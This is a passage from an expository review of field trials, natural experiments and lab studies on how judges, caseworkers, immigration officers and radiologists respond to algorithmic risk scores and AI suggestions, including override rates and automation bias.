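Research on those later problems is divided. He and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it by members of the same team, in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up at first but ended up with more complex code. They also cite a controlled experiment in which code written with AI was no harder for other programmers to maintain.

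## Randomised trials that show the score in some cases and withhold it in others

Override and acceptance rates don't distinguish deferring to a recommendation from independently reaching the same decision. Researchers can separate the two on average with a randomised trial, in which every case is scored but the decision-maker sees the score only in cases chosen at random. Any difference in decisions between the two groups of cases, beyond what chance would produce, is then due to showing the score.

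### A printout for even-numbered cases

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return to court.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation from the county's grid and the criminal history behind them only when the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see the case numbers in advance, so they couldn't steer a defendant into either group. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from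 the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

In the first year's data, which cover 1,891 defendants, Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge set cash bail for 25.2 percent of defendants without the printout and 25.6 percent with it. But the printout did affect who got cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the recommendation, including the recommendations that the judge never saw:

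| Recommendation | Hidden: cases | Hidden: judge decided otherwise | Shown: cases | Shown: judge decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 599 | 89 (15%) | 613 | 70 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 344 | 195 (57%) | 335 | 162 (48%) |
| Both | 943 | 284 (30%) | 948 | 232 (24%) |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when it was hidden and 75.5 percent when it was shown. This increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the agreement would have happened without the printout, which reduced the judge's rate of disagreement by about a fifth.

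Seeing the recommendations barely changed the judge's cash bail rate because it shifted decisions in both directions. If the judge had disagreed with the visible recommendations as often as with the hidden ones, about 21 more defendants would have received cash bail against advice and about 28 more signature bonds against advice, so the number given cash bail would have been nearly the same. Imai and colleagues also found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the PSA rated as risky.

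Even the 5.6 points may not measure how persuasive the judge found the score. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also received the printout, according to Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The lawyers could have based arguments on it, and the judge knew that they would notice a departure from it.

The first-year results also appear to come from a single judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the same judge decided cases with and without the printout, and Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, count only one judge in Imai and colleagues' analysis. The standard error of 2.0 points accounts for chance in which defendants got the printout, but not for how another judge would have reacted to it. Virginia's judges differed widely, which suggests that one judge in Wisconsin is a poor guide to judges in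 general.

### Checking accuracy when some outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a mistake if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who goes on to misbehave, or sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers can count the first kind of mistake from court records, but not the second, because the records don't show how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

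Random assignment allows a comparison anyway. Apart from luck, the share of defendants who would behave on a signature bond is the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, the judge must be setting unnecessary cash bail for fewer of them. The total number of mistakes in either group remains unknown, but the difference between the groups can be calculated:

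Change in mistakes = change in the share released who misbehaved − change in the share released who behaved

In Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts, 211 of the 943 defendants whose cases had no printout were released (given a signature bond) and then committed a new crime. With the printout, the figure was 202 of 948, which is 1.07 percentage points lower. The share who were released and committed no new crime rose by 0.67 points, from 494 of 943 to 503 of 948. Together, these changes mean the judge's overall mistake rate was about 1.7 points lower with the printout, but in a simple comparison like this one, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points in either direction. For missed court dates, the same calculation gives a mistake rate 0.8 points higher with the printout.

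Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated outcomes and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, which can narrow the margin of error. They found no significant change in mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. But if the judge changed 5.6 percent of decisions and every change corrected a mistake, the mistake rate would have fallen by only 5.6 points, and the simple comparison could have missed a fall of that size. The first year's data are good evidence that the judge responded to the printout, but much weaker evidence about whether the response helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method.

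The trial had no group in which the recommendation was binding, so its data give only a range for how the PSA would have done by itself. That range still shows that the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25 percent. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

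Whether the judge or the PSA is preferable therefore depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that goes wrong. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one release that ends in a missed date. Below that, they don't clearly favour either. For violent crime, the judge is preferable if unnecessary cash bail is at least about a third as bad as a release that ends in violence, though few people would give it even that much weight.

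### Thirty months of bail hearings

Danser and colleagues report that over the full 30-month trial, the printout moved bail decisions modestly but significantly towards the recommendations, more clearly for some scores than for others. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the printout was available and 58 percent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. An earlier report on the first year, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), also found that the types and amounts of bail varied much less when the printout was available.

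Several people may have decided cases over the full 30 months. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* uses the plural "Commissioners" for the court officials who hold first hearings.

The printout changed their decisions but not defendants' behaviour. In cases with the printout, 28 percent of defendants were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent in cases without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

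They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference to what defendants did. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of them would behave differently depending on the bail decision, for example by misbehaving on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

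If that estimate is right, hardly any tool could have improved these outcomes. Suppose the printout changes bail for 56 of every 1,000 defendants, as the first-year figure suggests, and 5 percent of them respond to bail. Then the printout changes the behaviour of about three people in 1,000. A trial would need several hundred thousand defendants in each group to detect this reliably, and the net effect would be even smaller if some changes were towards leniency and others towards severity.

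Dane County's result is in line with other research on courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Which children to visit

Grimon and Mills ran a larger child protection trial, which covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers met to discuss new reports. They sent an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20, as the tools in Allegheny and Douglas counties did. Like Douglas County's tool, it did not recommend any action, so the trial could not measure an override rate.

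The trial randomly assigned families to have their scores shown to the teams or withheld, and a family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Workers could ignore a score they were shown, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of cases.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to track how the children fared. Children whose scores were visible had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068). The evidence is slightly stronger for an index of six types of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children with visible scores (p = 0.046). That difference is about a ninth of the gap between children the county placed in foster care during the trial and those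 it did not.

All six types of visit became less common, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. But Grimon and Mills had not committed in advance to combining them this way, and counting each relevant hospital visit once, a simple alternative, gives a weaker result (p = 0.10). The trial is good evidence that the tool did not harm children overall and fairly good evidence that it helped them, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

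### Better choices without following the score

The tool did not make workers more likely to investigate children with high scores, nor did it change the total number of investigations. With or without it, teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate. A researcher who measured influence by how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the tool had no influence.

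The teams nevertheless chose different children to investigate when they could see the score. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was visible (p < 0.10). No investigator visited these children, so Grimon and Mills attribute the difference to better selection. Among the children who were investigated, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent when the teams could see the score and 6 percent when they could not. The investigators were not told the scores, though they could in theory have read them in the team's notes.

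Grimon and Mills suggest that the score freed workers to think about other things. It mostly summarised a family's history with child protection, which workers would otherwise have had to piece together from records, and it took no account of the new allegation. The summary may have left workers with more attention for what had changed in the family. Workers' notes offer some support for this, since those with the tool were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

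A high score isn't always a good reason to investigate. A child with a long history may have a high score when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse. The county had also investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little. Some low-scoring reports must be investigated, because state law requires it when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history.

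Workers may therefore have considered how much a visit would help as well as how much danger the child was in. Suppose one child has a 30 percent chance of serious harm, which a visit would reduce only to 28 percent because a caseworker already sees the family. Another has a 10 percent chance, which a visit would reduce to 4 percent. The score ranks the first child higher, but visiting the second would reduce the risk of harm by three times as many percentage points.

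The results require something like this. If the children left alone were 0.06 standard deviations less at risk, and they made up 70 percent of the total, the investigated children must have been about 0.14 standard deviations more at risk than those investigated without the tool. For harm to fall by 0.05 overall, investigations must have prevented all of that additional harm and a little more. This could happen if workers were good at finding the children whom a visit would help most, but that is a lot to expect of a decision made in a short meeting, so the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

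Grimon and Mills also considered whether the county should have required workers to investigate every child with a very high score. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and were not investigated later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so such a rule might have helped them. With the tool, the index for these children was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. Workers who could see the score had apparently already found many of the high-scoring children in danger, so a compulsory rule would probably have helped less.

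### Supervisors in Northampton County

In another child protection trial, decisions did move towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors had the score alongside the usual records, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or go into foster care. Little changed for children at lower risk. The county later received fewer new maltreatment reports about children whose scores had been shown to supervisors.

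The contrast with Colorado may arise partly because the decisions differed. Colorado's teams had to decide whether a new allegation justified a visit, and the score contained nothing about that allegation. A prediction based on the family's past may be more useful to a supervisor deciding how closely to watch a case.

The trials also measured success differently. In Colorado, new reports fell by about 5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance, while hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 percent. Grimon and Mills consider reports an unreliable sign of harm because whether a child is reported depends on who sees the child. The same concern applies to Northampton. A child who moves into foster care meets different adults and no longer lives with the parents named in the original report, so the number of reports could change for reasons other than the child's safety.

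### Influence on decisions and effect on outcomes

| Trial | Who decided | Influence on decisions | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, first year (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | One judge, 1,891 cases | Agreement rose from 70% to 76% | No detectable gain in accuracy |
| Dane County, 30 months (Danser and colleagues) | Court Commissioners | Modest shift towards recommendations | No detectable change in crime, missed court dates or days in jail |
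| Colorado (Grimon and Mills) | Teams drawn from about 170 workers, 4,681 children | No shift towards high scores, but different children investigated | 21% fewer injury visits (p = 0.068) |
| Northampton County (Baron and colleagues) | Supervisors, 4,752 referrals | More services and foster care for children at highest risk | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

A tool's influence on decisions is a poor guide to its effect on outcomes. In Dane County, people's decisions moved towards the advice but outcomes stayed the same. Outcomes seem to have improved in Colorado, although decisions there did not move towards the score.

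A score improves outcomes only if it changes some decisions, it changes them in the right cases, and those decisions affect outcomes. The last two conditions may not have held in Dane County, since the PSA predicted poorly and bail seemed to deter few people. In a Swiss experiment by Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, caseworkers for unemployed people mostly ignored the predictions they received, so the trial could show little about whether acting on them would have helped.

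Medical researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving doctors old cases, as Agarwal and colleagues did in an experiment with radiologists. Grimon and Mills list that study among those in which people overrode algorithms when they should have followed them. But they doubt that results from past cases apply to complex decisions in social policy. Someone reading an old file doesn't have to deal with a worried family, a limited number of investigators or the risk of blame if the decision turns out badly.

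### When the same people decide both kinds of case

In both the Dane County and Colorado trials, the same people decided cases with and without scores. This keeps the comparison fair, because a strict judge is equally strict in both groups. But what the judge learns from the printouts may affect decisions in the other cases, which is called spillover.

Suppose a judge would agree with 65 percent of a tool's recommendations if the court had never adopted it. After months of seeing scores, the judge notices that past missed court dates raise them and starts giving missed dates more weight in every case. Agreement rises to 70 percent where the recommendation is hidden and 76 percent where it is visible. Comparing these two groups gives an effect of 6 percentage points, but the tool has raised agreement by 11 points in the cases where the recommendation is visible.

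Assigning judges instead of cases would prevent this, since some judges would never see a printout. But judges differ so much that such a trial would need a great many of them. If there were only a handful, one unusually strict judge could create a difference between the groups that had nothing to do with the tool.

Repeat cases can also blur the comparison. In Douglas County, the researchers assigned teams by day, so a family reported twice could get a team without the score the first time and a team with it the second. Grimon and Mills kept each family in its original group partly to avoid this. Even so, 80 children in their control group had visible scores because their families had changed.

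Spillover can also make a tool look better than it is. If a county has a fixed number of investigators, sending more of them to the right children in the group with visible scores may leave fewer for the group with hidden scores. The gap between the groups would then grow partly because the second group was worse off. Grimon and Mills checked whether children with hidden scores did worse on days when a larger share of the other cases had visible scores. They found no sign of this, but the margins of error were wide.

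They also looked for signs that workers had learned from the tool. Learning would be expected to make decisions in the two groups more alike and so shrink the benefit, but the benefit was about the same in the first three quarters of the sample. It disappeared in the last quarter, but hospitals had had less time to record injuries to those children, and families who were reported after the trial ended all had visible scores. In interviews, workers said they had not deliberately changed how they handled cases without a score, though they may have done so without noticing.

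## Natural experiments from law changes, display faults and altered recommendations

Few courts or agencies will hide scores at random to run a trial. But sometimes a new law, a software change or a fault alters what officials see in some cases and not others. Researchers call this a natural experiment, and they can compare the two sets of cases much as they would in a trial. Because nobody assigned the cases at random, the comparison depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the change.

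The weakest version compares decisions before and after a tool arrives. If judges release more people after a reform, the reform may be the cause, but so may a crowded jail or a milder mix of arrests. Pooling many such comparisons gives a more precise average without removing this bias. Four natural experiments try to do better:

| Place | What changed | Comparison | What the comparison assumes |
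|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky courts, 2011 | A law added recommendations to existing risk levels | Defendants with and without a recommendation, before and after | Without the law, bail decisions for both groups would have moved in parallel |
| US immigration detention, 2017 | The tool stopped recommending release | Decisions just before and just after | Nothing else that affects release changed at the same moment |
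| A western US county, from 2021 | Child protection teams could see scores only in the morning | Morning and afternoon teams | Without the score, both would have made similar decisions |
| Allegheny County, 2016–2017 | A fault displayed wrong scores | Calls with wrong and right scores | The fault struck calls that were otherwise alike |

### Kentucky's new recommendations

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer described the defendant and the arrest to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. From 8 June 2011, a new law required the officer to mention the defendant's risk level, which had been optional, and introduced recommendations against money bail. A judge could override these recommendations by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

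High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law, so Albright uses them as the comparison group. She measures how much decisions changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, then subtracts the change for high-risk ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change in leniency that applied equally to all three groups.

Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring formula stayed the same. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences. She leaves those offences out because otherwise the people arrested after June 2011 would have differed from those arrested before.

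Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that rate by about 15 percentage points (16 to 17 in Albright's detailed results) relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly 50 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends before June, but Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check this.

Judges overrode the recommendation and set money bail for about 54 of every 100 defendants it covered. Without the law, they would have set it for about 69, so they paid the recommendation more attention than the override rate alone might suggest. If the law pushed no one towards money bail, judges gave up roughly 15 of 69 disagreements with the recommendation, a reliance level of about 0.22 on Guo and colleagues' definition.

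### Separating the recommendation from the score

The 50 percent increase may not be due to the recommendation alone. Because the law made officers mention the risk level, some judges may have begun to use it only then. Albright therefore treats 50 percent as an upper limit, and looks for the recommendation's own effect at the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Her calculation has four steps:

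1. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Their scores were nearly the same, but only those below had a recommendation in their favour. They also had a milder label and fewer previous felony convictions.
2. The labels and the difference in convictions existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting it from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.
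3. If some judges ignored risk levels before the law, the earlier gap understates the effect of the label. The cut-off between low and moderate risk helps show how many did, because the label changes there but the recommendation does not. The gap at that cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases.
4. The moderate label can be worth at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8). Wider use of labels in the remaining 20 percent of cases could then explain up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2.

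16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, so an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent.

This range is less precise than it looks because it assumes the 80 percent is exact. Chance could explain the difference between 7.9 and 9.9, and the earlier figures come from less than three months of cases. Albright also concludes that the recommendation accounts for most of the original 50 percent increase. But the 50 percent describes everyone at low or moderate risk, while the 30 to 40 percent describes only people near the cut-off, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the recommendation's share of the increase.

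A simpler test uses the roughly 7 percent of cases that involved a misdemeanour charge and a defendant with no risk factors (no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions). Judges could tell that these defendants were low risk without hearing the label, yet the law raised their chance of avoiding money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This is the best evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

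### Blame and other explanations

Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency safer for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that state law advised the release. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

p<sub>m</sub> × c<sub>m</sub> > p<sub>d</sub> × c<sub>d</sub>,

where p<sub>m</sub> is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will be rearrested or miss court, and c<sub>m</sub> is the blame the judge would face for it. On the other side, p<sub>d</sub> is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and c<sub>d</sub> is the cost to the judge of jailing someone.

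Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and the judge counts jailing someone as a loss of 1 and the blame for a release that goes wrong as a loss of 4. The judge sets money bail whenever the risk is above 12.5 percent. If the recommendation cuts that blame from 4 to 2, the threshold rises to 25 percent. A defendant with a 20 percent risk now avoids money bail, even though the judge's forecast has not changed. McLaughlin and Spiess's model adds a penalty for going against advice, while Albright's reduces the penalty for following it, but both give the decision-maker more reason to follow the advice.

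The court data don't record why judges made their decisions, and explanations other than fear of blame also fit. The recommendation came from the legislature, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the law. A software company's recommendation would not have that authority. The legislature also asked for a large change. According to Albright, a cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have advised against money bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

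The law may also have changed judges' estimates of risk, since the labels ranked defendants without giving probabilities. A judge who had assumed that "moderate" meant a one-in-three chance of trouble could have inferred from the law that the real figure was lower. This can't easily explain the change for defendants with no risk factors, whom judges would already have considered safe. Having to give a reason for money bail may also have discouraged it slightly, even if a two-word reason was enough.

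In another version of the abstract, Albright concludes more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which would include blame, effort and perhaps respect for the law. The effect on judges was uneven, since her earlier work found that they overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It also weakened as judges drifted back towards their old habits.

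### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its recommendations in the opposite direction. Its officers decide whether to detain or release noncitizens, with advice from a tool that assesses danger and flight risk. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

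*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. The chance of release, including release on bond, fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors partly offset this by reversing more of the officers' decisions to release.

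The nearly constant override rate is a sign that officers deferred to the tool here. The tool now advised detention for almost everyone. If officers had settled views about whom to release, they would have kept releasing about 10 people in every 100, and the override rate would have risen because many of those releases would have counted as overrides. Instead, the change halved releases, which the override rate alone would not have shown.

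Before the change, officers overrode well over half of recommendations to release but almost no recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges have been so unwilling to override advice to detain. He suggests the reason may be that officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors and so lack independence.

The study isolates the effect of the recommendation less well than Albright's. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time as it removed the release option, and Hausman cannot separate the two effects. He describes the new software as a way to carry out a decision to detain more people. If managers also communicated that decision in meetings or emails around the same date, the drop in releases would include the effect of those messages.

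### Scores in the morning only

A technical limit made a different comparison possible in a large, unnamed county in the western United States. From December 2021, its child protection department could show a risk score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon. Each team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers spent about 15 minutes on each report of abuse or neglect. The team could close the report, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 and a colour from green to red but, as in the Colorado trials, no recommended action.

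Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) conclude in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that the score had small effects. Teams with access to it took up slightly fewer low-risk reports and, of those they did take up, sent more to informal assessment. The effects faded with time.

Even these modest conclusions need caution. The paper describes a difference-in-differences design with about 130,000 observations, each a child named in a report. Such a design would compare the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before and after the tool was introduced. But the paper's discussion of limitations calls this impossible, because unreliable timestamps made it hard to tell morning meetings from afternoon ones in the earlier period. The main regressions on whether teams took up a report use only 6,845 or about 22,800 observations.

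The evidence therefore relies heavily on the morning and afternoon teams being alike except for the score. After the tool arrived, morning teams took up 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was 11 for both. If the score had caused that whole gap, it would have led to many more investigations, but Haim and Vaithianathan conclude the opposite. The cases may have differed in ways that the score doesn't capture. For example, on less busy days the department could pass reports left over from the morning to an afternoon team. Researchers can't subtract such differences without a reliable estimate of the gap before the tool arrived.

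The regressions also give conflicting results. Some estimate the effect of using the score, which supervisors could choose to do, and these show reductions concentrated among low-risk and medium-risk reports. Others estimate the effect of having the score available, which is the fairer comparison because teams did not choose whether it was available. In these, the effect was 8.5 points more positive for high-risk reports than for very low-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the score made no difference to high-risk reports.

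Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether the colours affected decisions by comparing reports with almost the same predicted risk on either side of a colour change. Most colour changes made no difference. Teams were more likely to take up a report, and to order a formal investigation, when the colour changed from orange to red, perhaps because they read red as a recommendation. But they were less likely to take up a report when its category rose from "very low" to "low", which makes little sense as a response to advice, so either result could be a fluke. Grimon and Mills's randomised trial in Colorado is stronger evidence about how teams use this kind of score.

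### When the score was wrong

Allegheny County's hotline offers a rare chance to see how people respond to wrong scores. The county's screening tool predicts whether each child will be removed from home and whether the child will be reported to the hotline again, and it displays the highest score for any child in the family. A removal score of 18 or more triggers the flag that requires screeners to get a supervisor's approval before dropping a call.

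After the tool launched in August 2016, a fault made some database searches return zero for families that did have records. Screeners could still hear the allegation and look up the correct records themselves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined the fault more closely in a later paper with the same main title. They recalculated the scores for 10,946 calls between August 2016 and December 2017, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate:

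| Score on the screen | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the recalculated score | 5,836 | 53% |
| Same as the recalculated score | 2,458 | 22% |
| Higher than the recalculated score | 2,652 | 24% |

Most of the errors were small. Some arose because the county's information about a family changed after the call, not because of the fault.

When the display understated a call's score, the odds that screeners would investigate were about 70 percent higher than for calls with the same recalculated score and a correct display. Screeners who simply followed the display would have investigated the understated calls less often. For example, if two calls should each have scored 15 but the screen showed 11 for one of them, they would have been less likely to investigate that one.

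Screeners made good use of information besides the score, but they did not necessarily notice that the score was wrong. The fault did not affect calls at random, and the affected calls may have been more worrying for reasons that even the correct score missed. Later outcomes support this: once screeners had sent these calls for investigation, the odds that the county would offer the family services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high as for comparable calls. Screeners may have reacted to a serious allegation without thinking about the score.

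The missing flags support the same conclusion. According to the recalculated scores, 2,849 calls should have been flagged, but the screen showed the flag for only 891 of them. Screeners investigated about the same share of these calls whether or not the flag appeared.

Screeners had not simply ignored the tool, according to Fogliato and colleagues. They investigated 65 percent of calls with such high removal scores before the tool arrived and 77 percent afterwards, while the rate for all other calls fell from 61 to 49 percent. The researchers suggest that most of the calls with missing flags still had fairly high scores on the screen, or that the tool made screeners pay more attention to family history in general.

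This part of the study is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the jump. A gradual trend is unlikely because screeners' decisions followed a similar pattern in 2015 and early 2016, but a new instruction to staff in August 2016 could have had the same effect. Most high-risk calls also lacked the flag, which makes it harder to be sure that the tool caused the jump.

The evidence is less reassuring when the tool exaggerated the risk. Screeners investigated calls with overstated scores slightly more often than comparable calls, though these investigations were no less likely to lead to services. The fault also wrongly flagged 41 calls. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate these, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This pattern would fit automation bias, in which people follow a system despite available information that it is wrong. With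 only 41 calls, neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Still, the pattern weakens the 2020 paper's claim that screeners resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

### Why screeners resisted and detention officers did not

The fault in Allegheny gave some families scores that clashed with their records, so a hotline screener who read the file had a reason to doubt the score. ICE, by contrast, applied a new rule to everyone. No single file would have looked wrong because of it, and an officer who objected would have been disagreeing with the agency's policy. Officers who followed the new recommendations were deferring, but they weren't failing to spot a mistake.

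Screeners were also well equipped to check the tool's score. Fogliato and colleagues point out that many had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and that they had little reason to stop reading the records because the tool displayed only a score. The researchers could not test whether either fact mattered.

The direction of the override may matter just as much. A screener who distrusts a low score can order an investigation without anyone's approval, and rarely faces blame for being careful. An ICE officer who distrusts advice to detain must release someone, and a supervisor may reverse the decision. Both groups therefore tended to choose what was safer for them. Kentucky's judges also fit this account, since they became more lenient when the law gave them a justification for it.

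If this is right, the screeners and the officers may be more alike than they seem. The strong evidence that screeners resisted the tool comes from cases where it understated the danger. The 41 false flags are the closest match to the officers' position, because resisting them meant choosing the more lenient option and getting a supervisor to agree. In those cases, the screeners seem to have followed the tool.

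## Experiments that deliberately supply wrong advice

The fault in Allegheny wrongly flagged only 41 calls, and nobody knows for certain which of those families needed a visit. Experimenters can avoid both problems by using cases with known answers and deliberately making some of the advice wrong. They can then separately measure how often people override bad advice and good advice, which an ordinary override rate combines.

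### Same override rate, opposite skill

Suppose Ana and Ben each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a system that gives the right advice in 80 of them:

| | Advice is right (80 cases) | Advice is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Ana 78, Ben 62 | Ana 2, Ben 18 |
| Person overrides it | Ana 2, Ben 18 | Ana 18, Ben 2 |

Suppose Ana and Ben each make 100 decisions, receive right advice for 80 of them, and override the advice 20 percent of the time. Ana overrides 90 percent of the wrong advice and 2.5 percent of the right advice, and makes 96 correct decisions. Ben overrides 10 percent of the wrong advice and 22.5 percent of the right advice, and makes 64. Following all of the advice would have produced 80 correct decisions. Someone who overrode at random would reject right and wrong advice at about the same rate.

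People who follow wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it, so experimenters also need to know how people answer on their own. When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

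| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the suggestion was wrong, they followed it less often than the other groups did but still got most cases wrong.

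These averages give an overall accuracy across the 40 mammograms of about 62 percent for the inexperienced readers and 71 percent for the very experienced ones. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70 percent. The inexperienced readers rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions, and lost more accuracy that way than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. A newer eye-tracking study by Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham makes the comparison with unaided reading. Its test set of 60 mammograms included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives, according to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026). When the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, the median share of cancers that readers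 found fell from 71 to 39 percent. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that readers also looked at those cancer cases less often and for less time. The advice seems to have affected how they searched the image as well as what they concluded.

A week later, the same journal published a study in which AI helped general radiologists find more cancers, bringing their performance closer to that of breast specialists. The two results are compatible. Suppose an AI misses 10 of 100 cancers, and each false all-clear lowers a radiologist's chance of finding the cancer by 32 percentage points. Radiologists would then miss about three more of those 10 cancers. If the AI's correct warnings helped them find eight more of the other 90, they would find about five more cancers overall.

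False alarms can mislead readers too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of those scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23 percent with it. The figure fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, too few to conclude that false alarms don't affect very experienced readers.

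### Missing knowledge and missing effort

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) could not check a suggestion the way a radiologist can by looking at the image again. The researchers asked 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as family background and favourite subject, and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Both sources were equally accurate. The errors in the predictions arose naturally, but the researchers knew the real results.

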